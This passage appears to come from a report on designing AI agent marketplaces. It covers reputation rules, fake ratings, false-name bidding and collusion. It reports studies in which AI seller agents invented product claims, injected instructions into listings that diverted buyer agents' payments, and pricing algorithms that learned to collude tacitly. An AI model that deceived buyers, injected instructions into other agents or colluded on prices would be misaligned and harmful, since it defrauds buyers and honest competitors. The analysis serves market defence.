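The rule ignores complaint rates below 7.5% so that honest sellers aren't penalized for occasional complaints. The penalty is 4.6 times as severe for sellers with the highest reputation (1) as for those with the lowest (0), because buyers in the model check trusted sellers less carefully.

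They tested it in simulated markets where 30 AI merchants sold products from real catalogues. The merchants ran on four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old. Telling the merchants to be honest did little when the instructions also pressed them to compete, and 63–80% of listings still contained invented attributes. Of the policies tested, CARP gave buyers and honest sellers the best combined result. Under CARP, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

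But the penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants lied. Lying fell only when a merchant whose reputation had dropped also received a note telling it to reverse the changes in its last listing. When the note was kept in later rounds, the invented share of added claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others.

A neutral note sent at the same times had no effect. But every merchant that received the real note also received a penalty, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the merchant's interest in its sales and how much from the instruction. An operator also can't write notes into the memory of somebody else's agent, although the agent's principal would have a reason to do so.

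Under a rule like this, honesty pays only under certain conditions:

- Misled buyers must complain much more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain. If 60% of misled buyers do, a seller can mislead about 4.5% of its buyers without penalty. If only 10% do, it can mislead half of them.
- Enough sellers must be nearly honest for the operator to estimate the normal rate of stray complaints.
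- The seller must expect to stay long enough for lost sales to outweigh the gain from lying.
- The agent must connect its falling sales with its own false claims.

The complaint condition is hard to meet for translations, because a firm may not discover a fault until it is in court.

Reputation can also encourage waste. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes AI experts selling services to buyers who can't judge what they need. Reputation made experts less likely to provide too little or to overcharge, but it made those instructed to value efficiency more likely to provide more than the buyer needed. A translator trying to protect its rating might have three checkers review a simple letter and bill the firm for all of them.

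### False ratings

U can buy itself a good reputation even if the operator accepts ratings only for paid jobs. It arranges for a friendly buyer to order a translation for 40, returns the money privately, and collects a top rating. If the operator takes 5% of each sale, 20 false ratings cost U only 40 in fees.

Mittal suggests giving more weight to the opinions of agents that trusted agents vouch for, but acknowledges that a group can vouch for its own members and that newcomers are at a disadvantage. The operator can also audit some highly rated jobs, since the provider may not have done the work.

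A rival can use complaints to damage an honest provider. If A does 40 jobs, it can expect two stray complaints, and a tolerance of 7.5% allows three. A rival that orders two more translations and complains about both brings the total to four, which is over the limit. The operator can ask each complainant for a deposit and return it if an audit finds a fault. The deposit has to be small, because it also discourages misled buyers from complaining, and their complaints keep sellers honest.

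## How buyer agents choose among offers, and how sellers exploit it

The proof that honest bidding is safe in a second-price auction assumes the bids are compared correctly. A program that sorts three numbers will do this, but a language model can be swayed by the text around them, such as C's story about the courts in the first section. To beat A honestly, B would have to cut its cost from 55 to below 40. Writing a sentence that makes its work sound better costs B almost nothing, so B will do that instead if it works.

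### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft in which every customer and business had its own agent. The customers wanted Mexican food or home improvements, and their agents could search for businesses, message them and pay them. The businesses' agents could answer questions and send priced proposals. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all of them fictional.

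Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and an order missing even one of these was worth nothing. The researchers valued a complete order at twice its average price. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a dish that costs 11 dollars on average. If the customer buys the dish for 10 dollars at a restaurant with outdoor seating, the gain is 12 dollars. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses 10 dollars. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

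They compared the agents with four simple ways of choosing:

- a random business that sells the right items;
- the cheapest business that sells the right items, whatever its extras;
- a random business that meets every requirement;
- the cheapest business that meets every requirement, which gives the highest possible welfare.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. The proprietary models beat the first two baselines when they had to write their own search queries. When the software started them with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the highest possible welfare. The open model Qwen3-14B did badly in both cases, sometimes stopping before it had paid and sometimes buying far too much.

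An agent with a hundred search results should do at least as well as one with three, because it can ignore the other 97. But every model did worse. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement gives these approximate welfare scores, where the maximum is about 2,200:

| Model | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
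| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(The paper puts GPT-5's fall at 44%, instead of the 30% in the table, and notes that GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.)

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini contacted all of them, but its score still fell. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, so an early proposal is more likely to be a poor one.

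### The first proposal usually wins

Early proposals mattered because the agents rarely waited for a second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal 93% of the time, Gemini 87% and GPT-4o 100%. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed of reply over quality. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5. The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 purchases, and the exact ratios are unreliable. But the preference for the first proposal is too large and consistent to be chance.

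Accepting the first proposal costs the customer nothing if all the proposals are equally good. But suppose C asks 80 for the translation and replies within a second, while A would ask 55 but needs a minute. The customer loses 25 by not waiting. A will also learn that a faster server wins it more work than a lower price does.

### False claims and injected instructions

The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Three tactics came from ordinary marketing: false credentials, invented popularity, and scare stories about competitors. The other two were prompt injections, which are passages written to look like instructions from the agent's own system. The milder one told the agent to choose the business, while the stronger one described a fake emergency and told the agent to avoid competitors.

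| Model | Marketing tactics | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version took payments from honest restaurants |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Payments went to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | False credentials and popularity won extra payments | Payments went to the manipulator |
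| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to tell | Too few payments to tell |

A chart caption in Microsoft's announcement of the experiment describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini, but the paper describes the two as about equally vulnerable.

Developers have since replaced all the proprietary models in these tests, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the marketplace on 2026 models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) is the closest test. It had 28 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between pairs of New York hotels, with every pair shown in both orders. Five small models picked whichever hotel came first 88–100% of the time. The other 23 mostly chose based on the hotels themselves, though some still favoured one position. The models saw both hotels at once, so the test can't show whether they would have waited for a second offer.

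The models also weighed price against review score differently. GPT-5.4 would pay about 107 dollars more a night for one extra point of review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, would pay about 500. A hotel that knows which model is shopping can tell whether to cut its price or raise its rating, honestly or dishonestly.

### What a sentence is worth

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents eight products in two rows of four, with the positions shuffled. Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an otherwise identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models disagreed about which column was best, so no single position was best for every agent. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

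All three models avoided products marked "sponsored" and favoured those with an endorsement from the shop. When another AI agent rewrote a product's description to appeal to them, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such effects in money. They showed a model two equivalent pairs of headphones, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the price increase that each sentence offset.

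| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| It is the best-selling model, with over 10,000 buyers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few are left | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the other says 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

If GPT-4o treated translations the same way, a provider with an expert's recommendation could charge 59 and still win slightly more than half the time against an equally good rival charging 50.

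A seller can use urgency to break a tie but not to support a higher price. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product that was running out 95% of the time, but it switched once that product cost about 2% more. Claude Sonnet avoided the scarce product. Relevance also mattered, as a recommendation from audio experts offset only a 1.9% higher price on a coffee machine.

A model isn't necessarily wrong to pay more for something that experts recommend, but these models had no way to check the claim, so an invented recommendation would have earned the same premium. Most of the models are older, and the results vary so much between them that an operator has to test the ones its buyers use.

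### When sellers' agents write the descriptions

Tang, Bai and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models in *Toolflation* (2026). They tested ten real tools that all claim to supply data about Amazon products, and ten Instagram tools, to find out which questions each could answer. Four of the Amazon tools could answer none. Buyer agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then chose a tool for each question after reading only the tools' descriptions.

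Each tool had a seller agent, which saw a real sample of the tool's output, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often, and it could rewrite the tool's description 19 times. All the sellers in a market ran on the same model, and the researchers tried five models. With every model, the sellers came to advertise data that their tools mostly didn't return.

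With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild, and buyers did about as well as before. More detailed descriptions often helped them choose between the good tools. With the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the claims had no support in the sample the seller had seen. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until all ten read much the same. A database of sellers' contact details could answer none of the questions, but it won customers with a description that presented it as a product tool.

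The buyers' success rate on the Amazon questions then fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. In these markets, buyers chose the first tool listed 61–79% of the time. Both buyers were capable, recent models, but even a careful reader can't choose well among ten descriptions that make the same claims. Buyers in the other markets avoided this problem only because the sellers held back.

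### Shops that agents ran

Buyers can manipulate sellers' agents too. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The Decoder reports that Claude sold goods below cost, gave discounts and free items to people who asked over Slack, and turned down $100 for something worth $15.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran a shop. The shop now mostly made money, but employees could still talk the agent into bad decisions. One employee claimed that everybody in their part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's new AI manager. The agent accepted this without evidence and, after a further suggestion, announced that an employee had become chief executive. It was also ready to agree to a fixed price, months ahead,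 for a large quantity of onions, until another employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

The AI manager's job was partly to stop the shop agent from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The manager ran on the same model as the shop agent and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful led it to run a business the way a friend who wants to be nice would.

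Checklists that required the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting worked better. The agent could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. But Anthropic changed several things at once, and its employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement can't be credited to any single change.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then took over the testing and found new ways to get free goods. Losses exceeded 1,000 dollars, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). The losses were small and the customers were trying to break the system, but customers of a real shop would also have an incentive to get goods for free.

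### Rules for collecting and presenting offers

Telling the buyer agent to be careful is the simplest defence, but it does little. Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore an offer's position and found no significant effect. Tang and colleagues had more success instructing the sellers. When they added one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly. But a marketplace operator can't rely on this, because each seller writes its own agent's instructions.

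The operator can hold every bid until a deadline and then release them together, so that a reply after one second has no advantage over one at the last minute. Bansal and colleagues tested no defences, but one of their results is encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini nearly always took the first proposal they received, but showed almost no preference for any position when they saw three identical businesses in a list. The drawback of holding bids is that a seller may run out of stock or withdraw before the deadline. A firm in a hurry can set a short deadline and ask sellers to include the delivery time in their bids.

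Releasing a hundred bids at once would again give the buyer agent too many options. Ordinary software can first remove bids that fail a fixed requirement, such as delivery by Friday, and pass on the best few. The near-perfect results with three good matches support this approach, although in that test the software already knew which businesses matched. Whoever writes the filter also gains power over who gets the work.

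**One defense is to use structured offers instead of free text.** If each bid contains only a price, a delivery date and a few other fixed fields, sellers can't add a story about the courts. But the format alone isn't enough. Allouah and colleagues found strong position effects even when agents received a plain ranked list of product data. When Buecheler and colleagues gave the same product descriptions as a structured object to Jev, a model that outputs a choice instead of text, the premium it would pay for the best-selling product rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. Offers should leave out the persuasive sentence, and ordinary code should do as much of the comparison as possible.

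The firm then misses anything the fields don't cover. B might be willing to reuse a translation the firm already owns and halve the price, but have no field in which to say so. Sellers can also lie in a field. Tang and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, having the platform show its own records of what each tool returned. This could work for data tools because the platform sees them run. For translations, the operator would need the audits from the previous section.

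**Shuffling the offers** stops a seller from buying the top position, but it doesn't make the agent choose better. If the firm's agent always takes the first of A, B and C, random order gives each of them a third of the jobs, and the average total gain is 45 instead of 60. Tang and colleagues shuffled the list for every question, and success still fell to about 30%. It is more useful to have the agent choose twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its choice changes, software can decide by price. This roughly doubles the computation needed for the comparison, and it catches a preference for a position but not a false claim that the agent believes both times.

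**The firm can separate reading from paying.** One component reads the sellers' text and fills in a form that allows only numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. A second component, which never sees the text, ranks the forms and pays. An instruction hidden in C's offer can't trigger a payment directly. It might still cause the first component to enter a false "yes" under "certified", so the second should check important answers against an outside register. The firm has to pay for the extra step, and asking sellers follow-up questions becomes harder.

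Project Vend used a partial version of this. The shop agent had no access to a payment interface and had to go through a human to buy anything. The AI manager did not provide the same separation, because it was the same kind of model and could approve the shop agent's bad deals.

A buyer agent can ask a person to approve purchases above a threshold. Suppose each check takes $5 worth of the person's time, 4% of purchases are bad and lose the whole price, and the person catches half of the bad ones. Each check saves 2% of the price on average, so checking is worthwhile only for purchases above $250. A seller could avoid the check by splitting an order of $1,000 into ten orders of $100, so the threshold should apply to the total paid to each seller over a period. A seller that uses several identities could still stay under it.

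Anthropic found in Project Deal that people don't always notice a bad deal. A person who sees only C's polished offer at 80 may well approve it, so the approval request should also show the best rejected offers, including A's at 55. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports a simulation in which much of the extra harm from combined exploitation of an AI's biases remained even when consumers independently checked half of its recommendations. Reducing the biases by three quarters cut the combined harm from 37.1% to 10.9%.

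## One agent posing as several

Caps on open bids, deposits and reputations rely on each provider using only one identity. A provider that bids under several identities can get round a cap, collect several shares of a payment, or abandon an identity that has a bad record. Auction theorists call this false-name bidding, and security researchers call it a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can take over other people's agents instead of registering new ones.

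Extra identities cost almost nothing, because software is easy to duplicate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every registration and rating made on three blockchains under ERC-8004, a standard for public registries that any agent can join. By 13 May the registries listed more than 170,000 agents, but only 3–15% of these, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description with an address for reaching the agent. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The paper flags 59–91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes. Without those reviewers, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum had no valid rating left, compared with 78% and 87% on the other two. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but it identifies owners only by their blockchain addresses, so they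 can get around the rule by creating a new address for free.

### Two payments for one job

In the earlier VCG example, P offers to do a two-part job for 100, and S can do each part for 30. Suppose S takes part as two bidders, S1 and S2, with one part each. The payment is the first amount in each row minus the second:

| Bidder | Lowest total cost without it | Cost of the other winners' work | Payment |
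|---|---|---|---|
| S, for both parts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| S1, for part one | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| S2, for part two | 100 | 30 | 70 |

If either S1 or S2 were missing, the other could do only half the job, so the buyer would have to hire P for all of it. S therefore receives 140 for a job that P offered to do for 100, and its profit doubles from 40 to 80.

This assumes that the buyer must have the job done and sets no maximum price. A maximum reduces the payment, but S still gains by splitting into two bidders. If the buyer sets a maximum of 80 and treats it as one more bid, S receives 80 as one bidder and 100 as two, in two payments of 50.

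The trick depends on P's package bid, which makes both S1 and S2 indispensable. If P offered each part separately for 50, S would receive 100 either way. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) proved in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that VCG is safe from this trick if a bidder never adds more to the total gain when more of the other bidders are present. S1 breaks this condition because it adds nothing without S2 and 40 with it.

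In an auction for a single job, bidding under a second name can reduce what the bidder is paid. If A bids 40 under one name and 45 under another in the translation auction, it receives 45 instead of 55. Extra names help in a lottery, because each one adds a chance to win. When the operator fixed the price at 60 and drew lots between A and B, each won half the time. If B entered under nine names, it would win nine times in ten, and the average total gain would fall from 52.5 to 46.5.

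### Why efficient rules can't prevent this

A false-name-proof mechanism is one in which each participant does best to bid honestly under a single name. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no such auction for several items can always be efficient. Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team*, cite the same result for a buyer hiring several providers. The numbers above show why:

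1. Suppose two separate providers, X and Y, each offer one part for 30. An efficient rule hires both, and it would still hire X at any cost below 70. It must therefore pay X about 70, or X would refuse the job when its cost was 69. The rule can't pay X less when its cost is 30, because X would then claim a higher cost. The same goes for Y.
2. S can imitate X and Y, so the rule has to pay S about 140 when it bids under one name. Otherwise S would split.
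3. Now suppose each part really costs S 60. P should get the job, but S can claim a cost of 30 per part, win, and receive 140 for work that costs it 120.

A rule that removes an agent's reason to split into several identities gives it a reason to lie about how much it values the items. An operator that wants to prevent both must sometimes accept an allocation that isn't the best. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best total value, which is two thirds for two items and a fifth for nine.

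Iwasaki and colleagues designed a rule that combines a maximum price with a penalty for larger teams. When comparing offers, the operator adds half the maximum price to the cost of a two-member team, three quarters of it to the cost of a three-member team, and so on. If the maximum is 100 and S bids as one bidder with a cost of 60, it wins and receives 100. If S poses as two bidders, its adjusted cost is 60 + 50 = 110, so P wins and S gets nothing.

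The penalty also falls on honest teams. X and Y would lose to P too, although they could do the job for 60. In simulations of buying a route through a network, the rule achieved about 80% of VCG's total gain on average. The buyer never pays more than the maximum price, but gets nothing if every offer exceeds that maximum after penalties. Iwasaki and colleagues left open whether any false-name-proof rule can always complete the purchase when one provider may do several parts.

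*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a bidder whose false identities back out after the auction. Suppose a provider can do only part one, and its false identity bids 0 for part two. The pair beats P's bid of 100 for the whole job, and VCG pays the real provider 100 − 0 = 100. The false identity then disappears, so the firm pays 100 and gets only part one. The firm can protect itself by paying nobody until both parts arrive, but an honest provider would then have to wait for a partner it didn't choose.

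### Two shares of a team's earnings

In the translation team, T with L earns 60, T with D earns 60, and all three earn 90. Suppose L appears as two agents, one that finds legal errors and one that corrects them, and the team needs both to get any benefit from L. The Shapley values become:

| | L as one agent | L as two agents |
|---|---|---|
| T | 50 | 42.5 |
| L | 20 | 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 |
| D | 20 | 22.5 |

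Four members can join in 24 orders. Each half of L adds 60 in two of those orders, 30 in six and nothing in the rest, so its average contribution is 12.5. The split lowers T's share by 7.5 and raises D's by 2.5, though D may not know about it.

Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues proved in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* that no rule for dividing a coalition's earnings can pay them out in full, treat interchangeable agents equally, and be false-name-proof, meaning that no agent gains by posing as several. If two agents are both essential, each must get half. If one of them poses as two essential agents, each of the three apparent agents must get a third, so the one posing as two gets two thirds.

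They suggest calculating shares for skills instead of agents and paying each agent for the skills it brings. Splitting into several identities then doesn't change an agent's total pay, but hiding a skill can increase it. Suppose a job worth 60 needs T's translation and either a legal check or a list of court terms, and having both adds no value. If one provider offers both the check and the list, each of those two skills has a Shapley value of 10, so the provider receives 20. If it hides the list, the check becomes essential and the provider receives 30.

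*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) presents the same group's solution. The operator calculates shares for the full set of possible skills and keeps their proportions when some are missing. The translation and the check then split the 60 in the ratio 40 to 10, so a provider that hides the list receives 12 instead of 20. But the operator must know every possible skill and what each combination could earn, and a skill can earn money even when it adds nothing to the present team.

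Finding a profitable split is NP-complete, so an agent in a large team may not find one. This complexity gives little protection in a team of three, where L can try the obvious split.

### Invented competition

Buyers can use false names too. In the second-price auction, the firm, like a dishonest auctioneer, could enter a fake bid to lower the price it pays. But the firm can't see A's bid, and if the fake bid were lower than A's, it would win and nobody would translate the document.

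Under the first-price rule, A receives what it bid, so a fake bid can't directly change its payment. But if the operator publishes the number of bidders, fake bidders can lead A to bid lower. In the earlier example with costs spread evenly from 0 to 100, A bids 60 against two rivals. If the firm adds three fakes, A bids 50.

*Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2025) studies this problem for a seller with one item. Its remedy is a first-price auction that hides the number of bidders. In Zeng's model, this is essentially the only auction that maximises the seller's revenue, never leaves a bidder worse off for joining, and gives neither side a reason to invent bidders. The drawback is that bidders again have to guess their rivals' bids. Zeng also cites an estimate that 22% of listings in a sample of eBay's car auctions contained fake bids.

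### Discarding a bad reputation

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all AI agents. One dishonest principal ran several of the sellers and described poor cars as good ones, in a different style for each identity. Buyers voted on whether each description had been accurate. When an identity's approval fell below 0.3, the principal retired it and opened a new one, which started at 0.8.

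With three dishonest identities, the principal took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it took 10–17%, depending on the buyers' model (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4). The buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less. Bids fell from about ten per round to six, perhaps partly because fewer honest sellers were left. Telling Gemini buyers to compare price, description and reputation cut the dishonest identities' revenue by about 30% in a market with six of them.

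The starting score of 0.8 makes it worth retiring an identity. If newcomers started at 0.3, a seller would gain nothing by starting again, but honest newcomers would struggle to find customers. Suppose a provider normally makes a profit of 10 per job and a newcomer has to work at cost for its first 15 jobs. Abandoning an account then costs 150 in lost profit, and every honest newcomer also loses 150 once. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when new names are free, a market can't do much better than to make newcomers pay in a way like this.

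An entry deposit does the same with money if the operator takes one for each identity. *SYLVA* (2026) describes a market that tests providers at random, deducts penalties from their deposits, and automatically closes an account once its deposit falls below a minimum. Deposits exclude providers without capital. They also do little against S's two bids, because the operator can't confiscate a deposit for an offence it doesn't notice. At 5% interest, tying up another 150 for a year costs S 7.50, while the second identity earned it 40 on one job.

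Another option is to rate a new provider by the chain of past payments that connects it to providers the buyer already uses. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 66 million agent payments worth $6.1 million. A thousand fake customers add little to a rating if they have paid only one another, so an attacker has to spend real money with honest providers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard rule that recommends what similar buyers chose. The method doesn't require names, but it also gives no rating to an honest newcomer without connected customers.

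### Tying an agent to its owner

Another remedy is to link every agent to a person or company that a court can hold responsible. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that this is the only workable approach because AI has no legal personality. It also argues that existing directories of agents establish that an agent is valid and can be found, but not who is liable for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique identifiers and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that agents can't pass on. ERC-8004 identities, by contrast, are transferable tokens, so a dishonest seller could buy one with a good record.

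In the scheme described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent would carry a cryptographic identity, valid for minutes and renewed automatically, and a token specifying the principal, task, allowed tools, budget and expiry time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which determines who is responsible, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary permission that the owner can revoke early.

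Payment systems already do some of this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how AP2 ties a user's signed authorisation to a particular transaction, and how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol proves an agent's identity to a shop. But S could sign valid authorisations for both S1 and S2. To catch the split, the operator has to compare the two credentials' owners and may have to trace who owns each company, since S could register a second one.

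These checks reduce privacy. If each bid names its principal, rivals can see what that principal is buying. The operator can keep the names to itself, but then it holds a record of everyone's dealings. Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted intermediary check each person's identity and issue them one pseudonym per market, which nobody could trace back to them. The operator would learn only that no person has two pseudonyms in its market.

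The checks also make the market less open. A hobbyist without a registered company, or a provider whose country's documents the operator can't verify, may have to stay out. An operator could let unverified agents take small jobs and require proof of ownership for larger ones. It could also limit the total value of small jobs that each buyer gives to unverified agents.

### One vendor acting for rivals

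Suppose A and B are separately owned companies that rent their bidding agents from the same vendor. They pass every identity check, but the vendor knows that A's cost is 40 and B's is 55. If it has B's agent bid 75, the firm pays A 70 (C's bid) instead of 55. A vendor that takes a percentage of its clients' profits would gain from this, and neither A nor B would need to know.

False-name-proof rules stop one bidder from acting as many, so they don't help here, where several bidders act as one. In an example from Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara with two real bidders and two goods, VCG is false-name-proof and each bidder pays 8 for the good it prefers. If each pretends to want only the good it prefers, neither pays anything. Agents can also gain by acting as one when a team divides its earnings. If a vendor acting for L and D presents them as one member, the Shapley value gives them 45 together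 instead of 40.

Acting for rivals isn't wrong in itself, and small providers may be unable to build their own agents, but a vendor that serves several of them can look just like a Sybil attacker. In Xiong and colleagues' Ethereum data, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents, partly because some platforms register agents for their users. An operator that bans everyone sharing a wallet or a writing style will ban honest customers of the same vendor.

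The operator therefore needs to know who supplies each agent as well as who owns it, and it can set conditions for the vendor:

- The vendor keeps each client's costs and instructions where the agents of rival clients can't read them, and lets an auditor check this.
- Its fee doesn't rise with the combined profits of competing clients.
- It tells clients when it also acts for their rivals or for the other side of a deal.

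The operator can also limit how many bidders in one auction may use the same vendor. But if the limit admits B and excludes A, the total gain falls from 60 to 45. If most providers use one vendor, the limit may leave hardly anyone to bid. Keeping the clients' data separate avoids that loss, but both agents still run on the same model and may arrive at the same inflated price without exchanging any information.

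## How agents come to collude

Now suppose that A and B have different owners and rent their agents from different vendors, so neither agent can see the other's costs or instructions. The firm may still pay too much if A and B collude. They might agree explicitly to keep prices high, or they might collude tacitly, with each keeping its price high because it expects the other to do the same.

### Rings in a single auction

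A bidding ring is a group of bidders that agree beforehand which of them will win. In the first section, B raised A's pay from 55 to 70 by staying out of the auction. Under the second-price rule, B can have the same effect by bidding 70 instead of its true cost. A's profit doubles to 30, and A can pass some of the extra 15 to B.

B can't gain by breaking the agreement. A still bids 40, so B could win only by bidding less, and it would then receive 40 for work that costs it 55. A can cheat by keeping the whole 30, and B can respond only by bidding 55 next time.

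A ring is much harder to sustain under the first-price rule. To collect the higher price, A must bid just below C's 70, say 69. B can then bid 68, take the job and make 13. To prevent this, A must promise B at least 13, which leaves A with at most 16. Without the ring, A could have bid 54 and made 14 if it knew B's cost. The ring is therefore hardly worth the trouble unless A and B expect to meet again. The economist Marc Robinson drew this contrast between the two rules in 1985. An operator who chooses the second-price rule because honest bidding is safe under it therefore also makes collusion easier.

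Under VCG, even bidders that would lose an honest auction can profit from colluding. Suppose P bids 100 for a two-part job, and G and H can each do one part at a cost of 60. If everyone is honest, P wins and receives 120, which is what G and H would cost together. Now suppose G and H both bid 0. They win, and the formula pays each of them:

(lowest total cost without it) − (the other's bid) = 100 − 0 = 100

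Each makes a profit of 40. The firm pays 200 instead of 120, and the work costs 120 instead of 100.

Neither firm would bid 0 alone, because if G bids 0 and H honestly bids 60, G receives only 100 − 60 = 40 and loses 20. But once both bid 0, neither can do better by changing its bid, because its payment isn't calculated from its own bid. Identity checks don't help, since G and H are separate firms. Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom counted vulnerability to this kind of collusion among the reasons why VCG is rare in practice.

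### How patient repeated sellers must be

Sellers in a marketplace usually meet more than once, which lets them punish one another. Suppose n sellers with equal costs offer the same service in every round. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the business equally. Competition would drive their profit to zero. Instead they all charge a higher price, which earns them a combined profit of 30 a round. If anyone undercuts, they all charge the competitive price from then on, a strategy economists call a grim trigger.

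Let δ be a seller's patience, so that a gain next round is worth δ times the same gain now.

1. A seller that keeps to the high price earns 30/n in every round. That stream is worth (30/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals (30/n) / (1 − δ).
2. A seller that undercuts by a cent takes the whole market once, for almost 30, and earns nothing afterwards.
3. Keeping to the price is at least as good if (30/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 30. The 30 cancels, which leaves δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

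Two sellers therefore need patience of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9.

The condition is easy to meet when agents change their prices often. Suppose a principal values money a year from now at 90% of money today. If its agent sets one price a year, high prices can last among at most ten sellers. If the agent reprices every day, the relevant delay is one day, and the principal values money a day from now at about 99.97% of money today. High prices can then last among more than 3,000 sellers.

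This condition assumes that rivals see a price cut immediately. If they take k rounds to notice, δ^k replaces δ. Five sellers with patience δ = 0.9 can keep their price up if they see cuts immediately. If a cut stays hidden for five rounds, δ^5 is about 0.59, which is enough for only two sellers to do so. Price cuts are harder to detect when sellers send quotes privately than when they post them on a public board.

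Meeting the condition also doesn't mean that sellers will collude, because charging the competitive price forever is just as stable. To collude, the sellers have to arrive at a higher price together, and each must believe that the others would respond to a price cut.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation and gradually comes to favour the best actions. Two such programs repeatedly set prices against each other, with no way to communicate, and learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, which made the first cut unprofitable.

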